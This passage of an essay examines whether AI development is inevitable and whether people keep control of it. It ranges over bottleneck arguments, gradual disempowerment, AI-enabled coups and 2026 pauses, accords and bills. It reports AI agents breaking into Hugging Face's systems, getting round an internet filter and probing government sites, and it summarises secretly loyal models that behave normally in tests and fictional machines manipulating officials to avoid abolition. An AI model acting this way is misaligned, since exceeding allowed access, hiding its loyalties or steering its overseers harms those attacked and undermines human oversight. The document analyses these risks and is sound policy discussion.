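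The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago takes this as a sign that Mechanize doesn't believe its own theory, since automation wouldn't need help if it were inevitable. That is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. But that choice matters more than they allow. If a country delays the automation of driving by twenty years, a lorry driver of 45 can work until he retires, which is nearly as good for him as if the country had refused to automate at all.

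Someone can also accept determinism and reject Mechanize's optimism. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose writer thinks that how an economy produces things largely predicts what its society will be like, observes that Mechanize argues at length that automation is inevitable but offers no evidence that its results will be good. If technology does fix the form of society, whether those results will be good is the question that most needs evidence.

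The historian Leo Marx objected to treating technology as a cause. Schneider quotes him in *Shells and peripherals*: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought people had come to credit technology with a power of its own, which relieved citizens of the burden of making decisions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites inevitability as a reason not to discuss what a company is doing. But it doesn't refute the argument about competition, in which people do make the decisions and each has good reason to make the same one.

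### What a faster laboratory can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the basic development of AI seems inevitable because market forces drive it, but that people can greatly change the risks. He also asks how much difference greater intelligence would make. Very intelligent AI may run short of something else it needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

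He lists five such limits. Experiments take time because cells grow at their own speed. Data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Physical laws rule some things out. Finally, there are human constraints, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.

According to the bottleneck argument, limits like these mean that faster thinking may not lead to much faster change. Suppose a vaccine programme needs 2 months of research, then 8 months of trials, official review and production. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would take 0.2 months, and the whole programme would take 8.2 months instead of 10. Even if the research took no time at all, the programme would still take 8 months.

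If research takes up a share s of a programme's total time and becomes k times faster, the whole programme becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. If s is 0.2 and k is 10, the programme becomes about 1.22 times faster.

Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. Making the last step of design ten times faster would have saved almost no time, although that step drew on years of earlier research that AI might also have shortened.

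The usual reply is that capable AI may also shorten the other 8 months. Suppose these are 5 months of trials, 1 of review and 2 of production. AI might find volunteers sooner and cut the trials to 4 months. It might also cut the review to a week by preparing and checking the documents. If the factories start work during the trials, production adds no time, and the whole programme takes about four and a half months. The wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill remains hard to shorten.

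Starting production early doesn't require AI, however. In 2020 the American government paid companies to make doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw them away. Amodei says that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Much of that difference concerns how much risk to accept for speed. At bottlenecks like this one, an AI could estimate the risk, but governments would still have to decide whether to take it.

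Amodei adds that a delay for each project needn't limit the number of projects. Suppose a team designs ten vaccines in turn, taking 2 months for each, and each vaccine then takes 8 months to reach the public. The last one arrives after 28 months. If research is ten times faster, the team finishes all ten designs in 2 months, and the last vaccine arrives after 10. This assumes enough volunteers and clinics to test ten vaccines at once. By similar reasoning, Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and he expects it to find ways around many of the other limits over time.

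*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress than Amodei does, because its author thinks institutions and laws are a bigger obstacle. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite complaint, that Amodei has no reason to assume AI will stay close to the level of the best humans. A far more intelligent AI might well find shortcuts nobody has thought of, but its intelligence would be less useful against a law that requires a year of safety data, unless it persuaded people to change the law or got around them.

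### From the laboratory to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject technological determinism. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control without drastic new policies. They distinguish three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Invention can be very fast even when diffusion is slow.

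Electricity is a good precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from it. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small ones.

But a change can be slow without anyone having chosen it. Cars took decades to spread, and few towns decided how far to depend on them. Slow change gives governments time to notice problems and respond, as they eventually did with seat belts, but they may not use it.

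The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through use in the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far beyond human ability develops in relative isolation inside a research lab. In that case, the slow habits of law firms would offer much less protection. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research makes this possibility harder to dismiss, though people still supervise the work.

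Medicine so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. One growing hospital group is limited evidence, but it shows that a hospital can adopt AI widely and still hire more radiologists.

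Software should be a harder test for the bottleneck argument, because few laws slow it down and AI is very good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports their results and adds that downloads didn't rise to match.

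If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding would make up roughly 36% of the work on a release, according to the formula from the vaccine example. This assumes that more activity means faster work, which is doubtful because programmers with an AI assistant may also save more small changes or write more code that nobody needs.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor call software development a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI speeds up the middle layer, execution. As Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, people still have to decide what to build and to check and answer for the result, and they have to understand the business well enough to do both. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that better AI alone won't remove these bottlenecks.

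People do seem to be needed to answer for the result, since a customer with a faulty payment system wants somebody to sue. It is less clear that they are needed for checking, because a company could let AI test the code and accept a few more faults. Firms may also need time to reorganise, as the factories did, so releases could eventually rise by more than 30%.

AI has also sometimes changed things quickly without any government deciding that it should. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack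 Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

None of the usual bottlenecks applied. Programmers needed no permission to ask ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, and those who did got quicker answers. Together they left fewer public answers for everyone else, including the companies that train AI on them, though probably none of the programmers wanted that. This is the kind of impersonal force Heilbroner described. But the comparison worked only because OpenAI and governments had restricted ChatGPT in some countries, so decisions about access did affect what happened, even though most people who relied on Stack Overflow had no part in those decisions.

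## 1950 to 2026: whether people keep the decisions once machines do the work

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy for humanity's good. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in production and suspects sabotage. The robot expert Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, to weaken a movement that wants to abolish them. Byerley keeps his office and his legal powers. But when an official disobeys a Machine, the Machine allows for this in its next calculation, so the plan goes ahead. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks humanity is better off this way.

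Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose control of machines simply by being too slow. He wrote that machines that learn may develop strategies faster than their programmers can follow. People might come to understand everything such a machine did, but only after it had acted, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, quotes his example of a machine that follows the rules of a war game. If the rules don't match what the country wants, the machine could win on points while destroying the country.

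Asimov and Wiener imagined specific machines that someone had put in charge. More recent writers worry about millions of ordinary systems that each do what their owners ask.

### Why governments and firms have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI ever seizes power. They define gradual disempowerment as the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work those institutions depended on.

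Kulveit and colleagues start from the two ways people influence institutions. People do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because firms and governments can't function without their labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

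American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. A coffee company serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because another employer needs their work.

Governments have depended on people to pay taxes, fight wars and do clerical work. This gave states a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a willing army. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

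AI could remove these needs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move into other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be little other work for them to move into. Governments would then raise most of their taxes from AI companies' profits and could automate much of their police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which fund themselves largely with oil money and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

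Competition then favours whoever delegates more. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and investors will prefer the rival. Governments compete too, and rulers have further reasons to prefer software, which doesn't take bribes or build a power base. Edi Rama gave a similar reason for putting Diella in charge of Albania's contracts. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave fewer people able to do the work if a country later wants people to do it again.

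In the last stage, people keep formal control but gradually lose effective control. Parliament still votes, but AI writes the bills, interprets existing law for members and runs the programmes they pass. An oversight committee would need another AI to check the first. In the studies described earlier, officials often rejected bad advice from software, but they could compare it with information of their own, and at this stage they would have less and less of it.

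Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever, living on dividends or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions. In the worse one, AI companies and their machines outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary households struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would become more dangerous if it shared out the profits from automation to replace lost wages. Citizens would lose the leverage they had when the government depended on their taxes, and the government would gain leverage over them by paying their living costs.

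The comparison with oil states is weaker evidence than it looks. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that oil had not generally made them less democratic, though other political scientists dispute this. Whoever is right, every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so these cases can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

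### Two countries that both delegate

An example with invented numbers shows how competition could lead countries to an outcome neither wants. Two rival countries each score 10 points for how well their citizens live. Either can hand most of its economic and military decisions to AI. Doing so makes the country richer and stronger, which adds 5 points to its score, but its citizens lose control over their government, which lowers the score by 3. It also takes trade and security from the rival, whose score falls by 4.

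| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A delegates | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

Delegating raises A's score from 10 to 12 if B keeps people in charge, and from 6 to 8 if B also delegates. A gains 2 points by delegating either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and score 8, although each would have scored 10 if both had kept people in charge.

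Suppose a country that delegates gains g, loses c by giving up control, and harms its rival by r. Each country delegates if g is greater than c, and both end up worse off if r is greater than g − c. If delegating took only 1 point from the rival, both countries would end up with 11 and would be right to delegate. So the argument holds only if much of one country's gain is the other's loss, which is truer of weapons than of medicine.

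The outcome also depends on how much of the loss a government counts. If citizens actually lose 6 points when their government gives up control, delegating is a mistake whatever the rival does, because the country loses 6 points to gain 5. But a government facing an election next year may notice only half of a loss that builds up over decades. Both governments would then delegate, expecting 8 points when their citizens would end up with 5.

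The example also has the countries choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year and agree to keep people in charge, and that each will delegate permanently if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gains 2 points a year until the other finds out, then loses 2 points every year after that. If governments value each year at 90% of the year before, cheating doesn't pay as long as the other country discovers it within six years. This is fairly hopeful, because an automated economy would be hard to hide for that long, though an automated army might be easier to hide. The result no longer holds if a short lead gives the cheating country a permanent advantage, or if nobody is left who could take the work back.

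### Owners, voters and advisers

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people comfortable, but doubt that either would preserve people's influence. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and the state would need its citizens less. Many people would answer that citizens will still have votes as well as property. In a post from February 2025, Kulveit complained that people play a "shell game" with the problem, trusting the state to fix the economy and then some other institution to fix the state.

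Pensioners are a better counterexample than he allows. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries protect their incomes carefully, largely because they vote. This suggests that people can influence governments through their votes even when they don't work. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and people count their votes and carry out the results. Their case is therefore stronger evidence that democracy would survive mass unemployment than that it would survive the automation of the police.

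AI could also give citizens more power. The residents of the mining town that lost its hospital could ask an AI to go through all forty thousand lines of the steel plan, find out why the hospital closed and draft an alternative. This would restore their understanding of the plan, which is part of effective control. Understanding alone wouldn't give them the power to refuse the plan, but an AI that helped thousands of residents organise a campaign would give them some of that power too. The government would also have AI, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that it could use the technology to predict protests and stop them before they start. It isn't clear which side would gain more.

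A third answer is that the drift can't happen if each AI is aligned with the person it works for, since people could tell their systems to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each one can follow its instructions while society as a whole moves in a direction nobody chose. In the two-country example, an AI adviser that served either government perfectly would tell it to delegate. But good advisers could also help the governments draft a treaty and check that both were keeping it, which would be worth 2 points to each. Alignment would make such a treaty easier to reach, but a government that expected a permanent lead might still refuse to sign.

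*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is serious because AI companies need customers with money, a steady supply of chips and electricity, and a reasonably calm country. If a third of workers lost their jobs in a few years, voters or rioters might well shut down the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that an interruption helps only if it comes while people can still force one. They describe revolution as a last resort that automated surveillance and policing would weaken.

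They also suggest ways to check whether the drift is happening, such as measuring AI's share of national output separately from labour's and capital's, or counting how many major company decisions AI systems make. If labour's 60% share held steady for another twenty years while AI took over most office work, their argument would look much weaker.

Instead of drifting into a handover, people could choose one or rule it out. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that many people in AI had recently declared themselves against giving the future over to AI. He agrees with them, but writes that rejecting a handover is not itself a plan. He notes that many also expect strong pressure for a handover and think the known alternatives look worse.

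### When very few people decide

Even if people keep making all the important decisions, almost everyone could lose their say in them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the risk that a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, cyberattack and weapons development. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen in an established democracy.

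Coups have always needed many helpers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises three ways in which Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove the need for helpers.

The first is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. An automated KGB unit would have stormed the building. The second, which is subtler, is that a model could be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company, for instance, could have a model trained to serve him while behaving normally in tests. The army might then buy the model without knowing about this loyalty, and engineers might use it to build later models that share it. The third is that a few people could have sole use of the most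 capable systems, perhaps because their company hadn't released them yet, and so could plan and hack far better than any opponents.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without plotters, while a coup needs someone who wants power and is willing to break the law to get it. Each danger can still make the other worse. A government that has automated its army for efficiency has already taken many of the steps a future dictator would need to take. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust their AI without other people to keep it in check, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power.

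But the remedies can conflict. As long as several companies have AI models of similar strength, none has sole use of the best one, which gives some protection against a coup. The same competition drives the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model gives a reason to expect control to concentrate even without a plot. And a government strong enough to make every company slow down would have a power that a would-be dictator would want.

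### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether people can still choose the pace of AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused training that summer after the attack. Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) said that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

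OpenAI stopped again in September and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced the pause to an agent that got round an internet filter during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

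The companies made all these decisions without any law requiring them to. This counts against the strongest form of determinism, in which competition leaves nobody free to stop. But every pause followed a failure that could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so slowing down may also have been in the companies' commercial interest. The pauses don't show what a company would do if its models were behaving well and a rival was about to overtake it. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

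Some people wanted a slowdown that didn't depend on each company's judgement. A non-binding letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons: AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly agents can misbehave.

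Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own staff's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

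Amodei's proposal closely fits the example of the two countries. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so it wants its rivals to slow down too and evaluators to check whether they have. He admitted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to let in evaluators, and OpenAI has since begun to allow evaluators of some kind. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. It also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reasons to look responsible and to grow quickly. Amodei was also under pressure from within Anthropic,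 where researchers had publicly warned a few days earlier that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### An accord without a brake

President Trump chose not to back a slowdown. On 29 September, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord asks each company to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of these checks.

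Amodei, Musk, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

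The administration preferred this approach on principle. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a change of direction from June, when the president ordered a scheme for the government to examine powerful models before their release, although that scheme was also voluntary.

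On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Its first message to the companies was sterner than the accord. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

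By early December the companies had promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), which reported these dates, says that Trump doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI and maintains that nobody can slow its development. Slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage in its competition with China, but that competition didn't oblige the government to let the companies choose their auditors or to make the audits voluntary.

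### What voters and Congress can do

Voters had a chance to respond on 3 November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the 56% may include voters who were angry about their electricity bills but had no opinion on how fast AI should improve.

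Local votes had more immediate effects. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count in which about 33 restrictions passed out of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres, while Crowell & Moring put the number at over 40. Landes says people were mostly objecting to costs and noise. Their votes still show that a town can refuse a data centre, although the company can usually build somewhere else.

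Two bills now before Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, go much further. They would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and halt work on any system trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would require safety tests and let the government block dangerous models. The laws might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to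 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The waiting period would matter most if AI development became very fast. If a company takes six months to build each new model, a three-month wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from one month to four. However quickly the machines worked, a company could produce no more than about four generations a year. That limit directly addresses Wiener's worry, provided that people use the three months to examine the model and can act on what they find.

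Casar replied to Amodei that slowing down isn't enough, and some safety researchers say the proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for them outside Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute instead warns, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that a president who can shut down AI models could use that power against companies whose models produce content he dislikes.

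The Cato Institute's concern overlaps with that of Davidson and colleagues, because a president could also shut down every model except the one that served him. The danger would be smaller if, as the institute suggests, the law precisely defined the risk that justifies a shutdown, for example as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and the government had to defend its decision before a judge. The institute accepts that these safeguards would slow the government's response to an emergency.

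Trump could also veto any bill. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. Some Republicans support rules for the most advanced models, so a modest law is possible, but a ban looks very unlikely before the next presidential election.

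In June, Amodei complained about the speed of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, while the Congress that Americans elected in November doesn't meet until January.
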